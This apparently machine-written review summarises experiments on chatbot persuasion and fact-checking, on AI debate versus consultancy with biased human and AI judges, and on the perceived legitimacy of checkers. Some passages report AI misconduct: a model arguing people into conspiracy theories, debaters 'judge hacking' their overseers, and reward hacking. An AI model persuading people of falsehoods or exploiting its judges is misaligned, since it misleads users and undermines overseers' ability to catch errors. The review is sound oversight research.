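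The stronger warning also made people less likely to change their minds completely. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 34.4% of those who saw no warning gave it up entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the warning about Altman. The warnings weakened persuasion among both Democrats and Republicans, and the difference between the parties could easily be chance. DiGiuseppe and Robison also did not find that the warnings worked better on strong partisans or on people who already distrusted AI.

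To see whether people stop listening to a chatbot they think is biased, DiGiuseppe and Robison had another AI model compare pairs of conversations and judge which person argued more and which was more dismissive. People who had read about Altman wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they dismissed what the chatbot told them.

DiGiuseppe and Robison think this fits best with people defending their party. It could also be ordinary caution, since people have good reason to question a source harder when they learn it may be biased. The extra resistance left people further from the economists' view. But the chatbot argued for that view in every conversation, so the experiment can't show whether the same warning would have protected people from a chatbot that was wrong.

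### Identity and motive

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the effects of telling people that a chatbot is an AI and of telling them its motive. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved their attitudes by 12.6 points out of 100 when it had no label, and by 13.1 when a prominent label identified it as AI. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them with facts and to conceal that it was doing so. Their attitudes moved by only 6.3 points, and they reported arguing against the chatbot more in their heads.

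The label probably failed because at least 98% of participants recognised that they had been talking to an AI even without the label. European Union rules that took effect in August 2026 require chatbot providers to disclose the same fact, but this evidence suggests that disclosure will do little to make people more resistant to persuasion.

Set side by side, the experiments look less contradictory.

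| | What participants learned or believed | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Boissin and colleagues | The speaker is an expert and not an AI | None detected |
| Goel and colleagues | The speaker is an expert and not a fellow participant | Stronger |
| Goel and colleagues | The speaker is ChatGPT and not a fellow participant | None detected |
| Ballot and colleagues | The speaker is a person and not an AI | Nearly twice as strong |
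| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The speaker is an AI | Practically none |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The AI has instructions to persuade and to hide it | About half as strong |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT may have biases of some kind | None detected |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | ChatGPT leans against the participant's party | 23–28% weaker |

The Bayesian model of trust implies that a label should affect persuasion only if it changes how competent or unbiased people think the speaker is. Many people may consider "AI" and "expert" about equally reliable, in which case swapping the labels would do little. Yale students in 1951, by contrast, saw Oppenheimer and Pravda as very different in reliability. A finding that the label has no effect therefore doesn't show that people ignore the source, because they may have trusted both sources about equally.

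*Just the facts* found that the chatbot persuaded people who knew it aimed to change their minds, so motive is not the full explanation. The British disclosure also revealed an instruction to hide that aim, which may be what put people off. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the disclosure only as a whole, so they can't say which part mattered. They also measured support for policies rather than beliefs about facts.

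Suspicion did not eliminate the effect in any of these experiments. The chatbot kept about half its influence in the British experiment and nearly three quarters in the American one. The arguments may have persuaded people regardless of who made them, or many people may have only half believed the warning. Grok users may not need a warning, because they already know who owns it.

### Chatbots with a visible slant

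Knowing a chatbot's politics doesn't always reduce its influence much. In two studies, He and colleagues used deliberately slanted chatbots. One searched left-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect left-wing principles, and the other did the same for the right. Participants saw examples of the outlets beforehand, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Most could tell which way each chatbot leaned, yet chatbots from the opposing side changed their trust in headlines nearly as much as chatbots from their own side.

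The one exception was true headlines that favoured the other party. For these, a verdict of "true" raised trust less if participants saw the chatbot as politically distant than if they saw it as more moderate. This is a reasonable response to a possibly biased source, since a left-leaning chatbot might confirm good news for Democrats whether or not the news was true. By the same reasoning, conservatives should have discounted the left-leaning chatbot when it rejected good news for Republicans, but He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines.

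The slant may have mattered less than DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings because He and colleagues' participants weren't told that the chatbot was biased against them. The topics also differed, since DiGiuseppe and Robison chose beliefs that each participant already held, whereas many of He and colleagues' participants probably had no firm view about a recent headline. He and colleagues' chatbots also had to cite professional fact-checkers where possible, which may have made even a biased one seem credible.

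When people could choose a chatbot, most picked one that shared their political leaning. In the second study, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. If people do the same outside experiments, they may seldom use chatbots that could persuade them of the opposing view.

### When the chatbot is wrong

Wrong verdicts also changed minds in both of He and colleagues' studies. In the second, they lowered trust in true headlines by 1.02 points on a five-point scale, almost as much as correct verdicts raised it (1.09), but raised trust in false headlines by only 0.27. When a chatbot answered "unverifiable", trust in false headlines fell in both studies, by 0.49 and 0.66 points. Trust in true headlines fell by an average of 0.63 in one study and rose by 0.19 in the other. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, however, an unsure verdict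 raised belief in false headlines. How readers interpret such answers seems to depend on the setting.

People might learn to spot an unreliable chatbot with experience. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using two-choice questions on subjects like physics and probability. Participants first answered alone, then discussed five of the questions, one after another, with an AI assistant. The assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

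| | Followed an assistant with a helpful record | Followed an assistant with an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn the right answer | 38% | 48% |

Participants who learned the answers adjusted well. Among those who didn't, the unhelpful assistant was about as persuasive as the helpful one, since the gap in the bottom row was not reliable. Arguing for the truth made the assistants more persuasive only when participants had started out very confident in their own answer. People who ask about a contested claim are usually in the same position as the participants who didn't learn the answers.

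Physics questions are also much less emotive than conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) adapted the original conspiracy experiment to test persuasion in both directions. They asked 2,724 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against it. The first of three experiments used a version of the model without its usual safeguards, the second used the ordinary version, and the third instructed the ordinary version to use only accurate arguments.

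| | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Change in belief when the AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 points | −12.1 points |
| Ordinary model | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| Ordinary model, accurate arguments only | +4.8 points | −11.2 points |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at spreading the theories as at refuting them, and the ordinary safeguards made no detectable difference. Participants also preferred the AI that spread the theories. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the AI that refuted the theories), found it more collaborative, and came away trusting AI more. They had picked theories they found partly credible, so its arguments supported suspicions they already had.

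The damage was reversible, at least in the short run. The researchers told participants that the AI had misled them and gave them a second conversation that corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. Being told about the deception gave participants a strong reason to distrust the AI's earlier claims, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the rebuttal.

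### Persuasion and accuracy

The instruction to be accurate made the AI much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, partly because in about 15% of those conversations it didn't really argue for the theory. In many of these, it began by supporting the theory but ended up opposing it as it set out the facts. When it did keep arguing for the theory, it was still 67% less effective than the ordinary model.

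It remained somewhat persuasive because true statements can mislead when an AI stresses the suspicious details of an event and leaves out the innocent explanation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had a model from Perplexity rate the accuracy of each claim. Even the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations raised belief by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment. Checking each statement separately would not reveal this selection of facts. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings also relied on selection, since true facts about one man could make the same chatbot look biased towards either party.

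In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that when further training or different instructions made chatbots more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. They tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing the instructions by as much as 27%. Both methods worked by getting models to use more information strategically.

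A chatbot with a sound case doesn't necessarily face this trade-off. When GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories, the instruction to be accurate slightly raised the average rating of its claims, from 89 to 91 out of 100, without significantly reducing its persuasive effect. The instruction made the chatbot less persuasive mainly when its case depended on falsehoods. However, there is plenty of evidence against well-known conspiracy theories. A checker with a correct verdict but little evidence might still persuade more people by exaggerating.

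A chatbot's success at persuading people is therefore poor evidence that it is right. Persuasion is evidence of truth only to the extent that true arguments persuade more than false ones. The ordinary GPT-4o moved people by about 12 points towards a theory and 13 away from it, so a shift of that size is almost no evidence of which side is right. A very large shift is slightly better evidence, because in the experiment without safeguards, belief moved by at least 40 points in the intended direction for 16% of people when the AI argued against the theory, and for 8% when it argued in favour.

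## Experiments on AI debate with judges who hold strong beliefs

In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o argued without an opponent and was about as good at spreading a theory as at refuting it. Debate adds an opponent. Its inventors reasoned that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge should reach the truth more often after hearing both sides than after hearing only one. That may not hold when the judge already has an opinion.

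### Why the judge has to be convinced

The judge's decision becomes the training signal, so an answer's truth affects training only if it affects that decision. If the judge rejects a correct answer, the model gets no reward for it, and in a debate the reward goes to the opponent who argued for the false answer. If all of a model's judges believed that masks never work, the model would learn to stop contradicting them.

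*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats wrongly accepting an answer as a more serious error than rejecting a good one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward. That seems right for occasional rejections, but less so if judges reject the same correct answer every time, because the model is then never rewarded for giving it. UK AISI similarly distinguishes noise, which a training process can overcome by asking often enough, from systematic error, which remains after repeated asking. Its research agenda lists people's prior beliefs among the likely causes of systematic error, along with limited attention and moral blind spots.

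### Debate and consultancy step by step

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, in *AI safety via debate*. Their early experiments used images, and the debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify them. Rahman and colleagues adapted the method to disputed facts about COVID-19. Each of their debates went as follows:

1. The judge reads a claim, marks it true or false, and states a confidence from 0 to 100.
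2. One copy of GPT-4o argues that the claim is true and another that it is false. Both can cite web pages, including misinformation, which the judge can't open.
3. Debater A speaks, then debater B, and then the judge can question either of them or point out a problem. This happens three times.
4. The judge gives a final answer, a new confidence rating and a written reason.

Consultancy begins and ends the same way as debate, but in between the judge talks to a single AI, whose assigned answer is right half the time. An earlier study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), points out that the judge alone must then draw out the truth. Researchers use consultancy as a stand-in for ordinary training, in which a person rates a model's answer and nobody argues against it. The comparison is harsh, because a real model is usually right more than half the time and the consultant's instructions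 put winning ahead of absolute honesty.

### Judges with views about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 Americans. Half held mainstream views, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. In 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, the participants judged claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers.

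| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while the difference for sceptics was 4.7 points, which could be chance. The difference was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate.

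The consultancy sessions also show that persuasion was only loosely related to accuracy. When the consultant disagreed with the judge's first answer, it won the judge over in 74.7% of sessions if it was right and 50.7% if it was wrong. Wrong consultants talked mainstream judges out of a correct answer 60.5% of the time and sceptics 39.1% of the time.

Judges could therefore tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but they mostly started out right, so a consultant who disagreed with them was usually wrong. The percentages imply that consultants talked judges out of their first answer in 133 sessions, and that the judge ended up with a false answer in 71 of those. If the AI were instead right nine times in ten, independently of the judge, and persuaded people at the same rates, about 89% of the changes of mind would be improvements. This would be mostly due to the AI's accuracy rather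 than the judges' ability to assess arguments, because the AI would be right in 84% of all its disagreements with judges, whether or not it persuaded them.

Consultancy also made judges' confidence less trustworthy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the actual outcome. Lower is better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Debate improved judges' average score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335.

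These results need to be read with care because the debates came after the consultancies, and the researchers invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, chosen for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. These judges started the debates only slightly more accurate than the full group had been in consultancy, so they probably didn't know much more about COVID-19. But they may have been better at weighing arguments, and they had already had practice.

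The claims may also have been less contested than the pandemic as a whole. Before any help from AI, sceptics were almost as accurate as mainstream judges, so their general views on the pandemic did little to predict their answers. For example, judges assessed claims that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones and that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure. A vaccine sceptic can accept either claim without giving up an important belief.

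Strong beliefs about the particular claim are a better test. Among judges who began with a wrong answer and a confidence of at least 70, debate corrected 33.3% of them and consultancy 41.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among judges who began with a wrong answer and a confidence below 40, debate corrected 61.5%.

### Judges who know little about the topic

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments, with 507 people and ten scientific topics that most of them knew little about. Each person took part in only one session, so no one had practice from an earlier one.

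Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that someone has developed aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound, or that no one has. They then chose between two specific statements, each consistent with one of the general ones. In this example, the specific statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and that it funded early research into them and gave up. Finally, participants read a debate about the specific statements between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose between those statements again. The debaters wrote simultaneously, so neither could reply to the other within a round.

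Among the 92 people who read a debate about the statements they judged, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73. The debate group finished nine points more accurate than the consultant group, after starting ten points behind. With so few people, that final gap could also be due to chance, so the case for debate rests mainly on the improvement within the debate group.

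The accuracy of people who began with the wrong general picture rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so even after the debate they chose the false statement more often than the true one. They weren't very committed to their initial view, since their average confidence before the debate was only 61.

To test whether people could apply what they learned from a debate more broadly, Carro and colleagues asked another 89 people to judge a different statement on the same subject after the debate. Their accuracy was 58.4%, about the same as that of people who judged the debated statement, but not reliably better than guessing.

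### Protecting right answers

Debate had an advantage in both experiments, and the advantage had the same source. The figures below are shares of all sessions or participants. Those for Rahman and colleagues are calculated from the percentages they reported.

| | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 9.6% | 16.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 19.0% | 17.6% |
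| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 22.5% | 20.0% |

Debate corrected about as many wrong judges as consultancy did, but it did better overall because it led far fewer judges away from a correct answer. This makes sense because a consultant assigned the wrong answer can mislead a judge unopposed, whereas in a debate someone always defends the correct answer. But a judge who starts out wrong also hears a debater argue for their answer.

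*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a similar result with AI judges checking computer code and logic puzzles. It used a fairer version of consultancy, in which the AI argued for its own answer. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong answers that judges endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected about the same share of right answers.

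This is good news for training because it means fewer rewards for falsehoods. It is less encouraging for the problem of people refusing to accept correct verdicts, since consultancy corrected about as many people as debate did, even though half the consultants argued for the wrong answer.

### How confirmation bias threatens oversight

Recchia and colleagues argue that debate works best when the judge has no prior opinion and doesn't know which side the AI favours. Real overseers will seldom meet these conditions, because they will have beliefs about many of the questions and will often see or be able to guess the AI's answer. They may also assume that the AI is competent because someone is paying them to evaluate it. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, would then lead them to approve the AI's mistakes.

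Their first study gave each of 192 people four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants discussed the questions with a GPT-3.5 model that got three of the four right when asked directly. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by adopting the model's answer every time. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. These people moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when it was wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall.

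In the second study, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after reading GPT-4's answer. Their final accuracy was 73% or 74%, depending on whether they also had an AI-written list of things to check. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

In these studies, people's expectations favoured the AI. On a contested claim, a judge's own convictions may bias them against it, and the two biases need opposite remedies. Making judges more suspicious of the AI would help with automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily, but would make it even harder to persuade a sceptic of a correct answer. Presenting arguments for both sides is appealing partly because nobody has to know in advance which way the judge leans.

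A judge may reject even a good argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates on a logic task in which an AI judge chose wrongly. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. Human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) chose wrongly in 161 of 953 cases. Most of their errors in debates happened because the debater with the correct answer performed poorly, usually in choosing quotations. Better debaters could fix that problem, but they could not stop a judge from ignoring a decisive point.

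Training could make biases worse, because it rewards whatever persuades the judge. If judges tend to accept claims that flatter their politics, a debater that happens to make such claims will win more often, and training will strengthen the habit. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues more generally that optimisation concentrates an AI's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Carro and colleagues cite two training experiments from 2026. In one, debate training made models more accurate at mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which researchers call judge hacking. In the other, debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted.

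### Replacing the human judge

If people's beliefs make their verdicts less accurate, a developer could use an AI judge instead. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o assumed identities based on the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. When the debaters also knew these details, GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the humans and 69.8% for GPT-4o without an assumed identity.

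Carro and colleagues found much less benefit. They used judges weaker than the debaters, and all of these models are now well behind the best available. When judges had no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while GPT-4o and two Gemini models didn't change significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a nearly significant drop, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

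A likely reason is that the models already knew most of the facts, so they could learn little from a debate and might be confused by it. Giving the judges false beliefs left more room for improvement, and two models then improved significantly, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. When its instructions included a correct general belief, debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4%. When they included a false one, debate lowered its accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. This looks like an extreme case of confirmation bias, but the model may only have been following its instructions, which told it to answer from the assigned perspective and also to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons.

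How an AI judge treats a critic also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that, in the two pairings where debate didn't help, judges checked answers much less often once a critic had spoken. They summarised the critic's objection as testimony even though they could have tested it. The critics in those pairings were also no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers.

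### Juries of judges

UK AISI suggests several ways to reduce the damage from individual judges' errors, including pooling their answers, giving more weight to confident ones and letting judges talk before they decide. The mathematics of pooling goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. If each judge is right with probability q, independently of the others, the majority of a three-person jury is right with probability

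q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

At q = 60%, a majority of three judges is right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of seven is right 71% of the time. At q = 40%, adding judges lowers accuracy, to 35.2% with three and 29% with seven.

After the experiments, Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. A majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%, the highest accuracy of any arrangement of human judges. Most of the improvement came from the debate itself. Individuals in the three experiments that supplied the groups were right 58.6% of the time after the debate, and by Condorcet's formula, a majority vote among three such people would be right about 63% of the time.

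A group's makeup mattered much more than its voting method. With weighted voting, groups in which most members began with the right general belief finished at 86.1%, compared with 44.4% for groups in which most began with the wrong one.

This is why varied juries have been proposed. Carro and colleagues credit the theoretical argument to a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. If every juror has the same bias, a dishonest debater needs only one argument that exploits it, and a majority vote will preserve the error. If their biases differ, an argument that exploits one juror's bias should fail with others.

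The evidence so far comes mostly from AI panels. When seven judges drawn from different models, with different assumed identities, discussed the case after the debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Among the copies, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (16.5% against 8.6%). In the varied panels, they gave up wrong answers more often (27.8% against 11.1%). Since the varied panels differed in both models and identities, it is unclear which of these helped.

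Combining different models may not improve accuracy much. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. Its best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

In Carro and colleagues' groups of human judges, discussion barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. On a contested claim, a varied jury might start out evenly split. It would then reach the right answer only if the debate moved people who were wrong more than people who were right. Debate did this in both human experiments, but on claims that few people would argue about in everyday life.

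### A verdict for people who did not watch

These results may not carry over to public fact-checking, because the human judges worked under different conditions. They were paid volunteers. In Rahman and colleagues' study, they spent about 11 minutes on each claim and had to write at least 50 characters in every round. Nobody from their own political side was watching, so they faced no social penalty for admitting a mistake. A reader on X can scroll past the argument, and may have to concede the point in public.

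The AI systems argued for assigned positions, and the researchers had not trained them against these particular judges. The experiments therefore estimate how debate performs against ordinary persuasion, but not how it would perform against a debater trained for months to say what its judges want to hear.

To score the judges, the researchers also had to know the answers, which excludes claims on which experts disagree. Even then, the answers may be debatable. Carro and colleagues wrote their statements from reliable sources but did not have specialists check them. One general statement they count as true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but a judge who took this to mean working hearts and kidneys could reasonably disagree. Some disputes also have no factual answer for a debate to uncover. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal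 and colleagues list contested values and biased judgment as separate obstacles to human supervision.

None of these experiments tested whether anyone besides the judge would accept the decision. Unlike a judge who changes sides after hearing the arguments, everyone else learns only that a judge found the claim false after a debate. If such judges are right 70% of the time, a reader who starts out 80% sure of the claim, as in the gun ownership example, should still be 63% sure after the verdict, and so has little reason to give way. A jury would have to be much more accurate than any human jury tested so far before its verdict alone could reasonably settle a firm disagreement.

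A platform could publish the whole debate so that readers can judge the arguments for themselves. Participants in Carro and colleagues' study did roughly this. They read a finished debate without being able to ask questions, and they improved. But they read it before anyone had announced a result. People who already know that the verdict went against them may read the same debate looking for signs of rigging.

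The choice of judges might help more. A Republican senator's rejection of the death panel rumour seemed to work best among careful readers, and a ruling against a sceptical claim might be similarly persuasive if the panel included sceptics. People also accept the verdicts of court juries whose trials they never attended, although surveys are needed to show whether they would accept those of juries that judge facts online. If they would, the jury would need members whom sceptics see as representing them, which is different from the variety that makes a jury accurate. Seven AI models with different weaknesses might catch one another's errors, but a vaccine sceptic is unlikely to regard any of them as a representative.

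An experiment could separate these effects by giving people the same verdicts and varying only whether they came from a single AI, a debate judged by strangers, or a debate judged by a panel that included members of their own side. Some of the verdicts would have to be wrong, to test whether people also accept a mixed panel's mistakes.

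## Surveys of which checkers people regard as legitimate

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why people accept decisions that others make against them, such as jury verdicts and court rulings, even though they may think those decisions are wrong. Researchers have recently used the same methods to ask who should judge posts on social media.

### Why losers sometimes accept a decision

In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker proposed that people's satisfaction with the settlement of a dispute depends partly on whether they think the process was fair. According to *What is procedural justice?*, their data and later research strongly supported this. Tyler (2007), in *Does the American Public Accept the Rule of Law?*, describes four things that make a process seem fair: a chance for people to put their case (voice), an authority that applies the same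 rules to everyone and relies on facts (neutrality), respectful treatment, and a belief that the authority's motives are good.

Tyler analysed interviews with 1,656 people in Oakland and Los Angeles who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Their views on the fairness of the procedure and the trustworthiness of the authority accounted for 79% of the variation in how willingly they deferred to judges. Adding whether the outcome was favourable and fair raised this only to 82%. For the police, the figures were 84% and 85%.

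These percentages probably exaggerate the importance of procedure. Tyler's measure of deference included agreeing that the official "generally did a good job", and the measure of trust included agreeing that the official "tried to do the right thing by me". Most people who agree with one of these statements will agree with the other. People's ratings of how fair the procedure was may also depend on the result. A driver might decide that a police officer was unfair because the officer issued a fine. The analysis would then attribute most of the fine's effect on the driver's deference to procedure.

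Evidence on later behaviour is more convincing. Tyler cites a study of drink-drivers in Canberra in which those who experienced a fairer procedure were more likely to obey the law several years later.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether fair procedure helps an institution win acceptance for unpopular rulings. The political scientist James Gibson concluded in 1989 that fair procedure made no difference to acceptance when the US Supreme Court upheld an unpopular group's right to demonstrate. Tyler and Rasinski reanalysed the same survey in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions*. When they allowed perceived fairness to affect acceptance indirectly as well as directly, Gibson's conclusion no longer held.

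A platform could apply these ideas by letting authors reply before it labels their posts and holding both parties' politicians to the same standard. But *What is procedural justice?* reports that what people mean by a fair procedure varies with the situation, so findings about courts may not carry over to fact-checks.

### Turning legitimacy into a number

Gibson distinguished support for a particular decision from a general reserve of goodwill that helps people tolerate decisions they dislike. Pan and colleagues adapted Gibson's survey questions to content moderation. Their participants rated their agreement with five statements about whoever had made a decision, each on a five-point scale:

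- They were satisfied with how it handled the decision.
- It can be trusted.
- It can be fair and impartial.
- Facebook should keep using it.
- It should be the authority that makes such decisions.

The answers are added up to give a score with a range of 20 points. Only the last statement comes close to Estlund's question about what makes someone boss. People tended to answer all five statements similarly, so the score may partly measure general approval rather than a belief that the decision-maker is entitled to decide.

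### Experts, juries and algorithms on Facebook

Pan and colleagues surveyed 93 American Facebook users about nine real posts on which people disagreed sharply, three each involving misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence. Each participant saw four posts and read that Facebook had removed or kept each one. The researchers chose each outcome at random and attributed one decision to a paid contractor, one to an algorithm, one to a panel of experts and one to a jury of users.

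Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. No other difference between the processes was statistically significant. The researchers had expected juries to do best because juries are democratic and independent of the company. In written comments, 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own opinions.

When participants compared the four processes directly, 51% chose the algorithm as the most impartial and 28% chose experts. But only 30% chose the algorithm as the most trustworthy, and 34% chose it as the least trustworthy. Many thought it would miss nuance and context. An AI company that persuaded people its checker was unbiased would therefore still have to persuade them that the checker could account for nuance and context.

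Agreement with the decision mattered more than who made it. Participants rated their agreement with the outcome on a five-point scale. Each step up raised the legitimacy score by about 1.9 points, and the score was about 7.4 points higher for complete agreement than for complete disagreement. Replacing an algorithm with an expert panel raised the score about as much as a one-step increase in agreement, for example from disagreeing to being neutral.

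### Juries that match experts

Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger survey, of 3,000 Americans, in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*. Participants rated bodies that might decide whether to label online content "harmfully misleading". To separate legitimacy from agreement, the researchers told everyone to suppose they disagreed with the body's decision. Participants answered five similar questions on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4.

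| Who decides | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Three experts in the subject | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Three journalists | 3.7 |
| Three laypeople, politically balanced | 3.6 |
| Three laypeople from a nationally representative pool | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the company | 2.8 |
| A coin flip | 2.8 |

Participants rated the algorithm only slightly above the coin, which suggests that people give very little authority to a program they know nothing about. The result may not describe attitudes to a current chatbot that explains its answers, because the survey took place in summer 2023 and participants learned nothing about how the algorithm worked or how accurate it was.

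Ratings of lay juries rose when the jury had 30 members instead of three, when jurors had to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and when they could discuss the case. Increasing the jury from 30 to 3,000 members did not raise ratings further. With all three improvements, the nationally representative jury scored 4.21 and the politically balanced one 4.15, about the same as subject experts who worked separately (4.17). Experts who could discuss the case scored higher, at about 4.33, but when participants had to choose between two bodies, they picked the best lay juries about as often as these experts.

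Democrats and Republicans gave lay juries similar ratings, but Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did. Even so, Republicans preferred experts to a basic jury of three laypeople, and rated subject experts and fact-checkers above every other basic option. They preferred the improved lay juries to experts who discussed the case, while Democrats preferred the experts. Requiring jurors to pass the knowledge test generally raised ratings among Republicans too, so Martel and colleagues think Republicans' doubts are more about who the experts are than about expertise itself.

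This suggests that both sides might accept a mixed jury's verdicts, although the participants never saw a real one. People ask more than a million questions a year on X, too many for a jury of 30 to answer. Martel and colleagues suggest that juries or experts could instead set the standards for training and evaluating an algorithm. Participants in their survey didn't rate this arrangement, and people who accept a jury's verdicts might not accept those of a program that learned from it.

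### Errors, overseers and appeals

Two studies by the same pair of researchers provide some evidence on how safeguards affect the legitimacy of an algorithm. Both used vignettes, which are short descriptions with randomly varied details. Participants used a slider from −100 to 100 to show how strongly they agreed that a decision was legitimate. All were users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, so they don't represent the public.

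Waldman and Martin's *Governing algorithmic decisions* covers public decisions, such as which potholes to mend and which prisoners to parole. In the study, 294 people rated decisions by a computer program, and another 305 rated decisions by people. Programs that were wrong 10% of the time received an average rating of 18. The average was about zero at a 20% error rate and −26 at 50%. Each additional ten percentage points of error lowered the rating by 10.8 points for programs and 14.8 for human decision-makers. This seems to contradict the finding that people forgive human mistakes more readily, but the participants read about an error rate and did not watch anyone make mistakes.

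| Who decided, and with what safeguard | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Program, with no notice or oversight | −26.4 |
| Program, and the organisation tells citizens about it | −3.9 |
| Program, with a professional overseeing the decision | 8.9 |
| People | −8.7 |

With the error rate held constant, hiring an overseer instead of only notifying people raised the rating by 11 points, about as much as cutting the program's error rate by ten percentage points. The vignettes stated the error rate and varied it independently of the oversight, although people may still have assumed that the overseer would catch mistakes. An organisation could therefore gain perceived legitimacy by hiring an overseer who has no effect on the results.

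In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) ran nine surveys, each of 384 to 538 people, about decisions by companies, including hiring people, paying insurance claims and removing videos. People saw decisions with an overseer as no more legitimate than decisions they were simply told a computer had made, and sometimes as less legitimate. Perhaps people expect an overseer on the company's payroll to take its side. Independent audits and impact assessments also did little or nothing to make decisions seem more legitimate.

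The right to appeal to a review board helped more, mainly when the decision had gone badly for the person concerned.

| | Average rating without an appeal | Average rating with an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 33.2 | 35.8 |
| Bad outcome | −4.1 | 17.9 |

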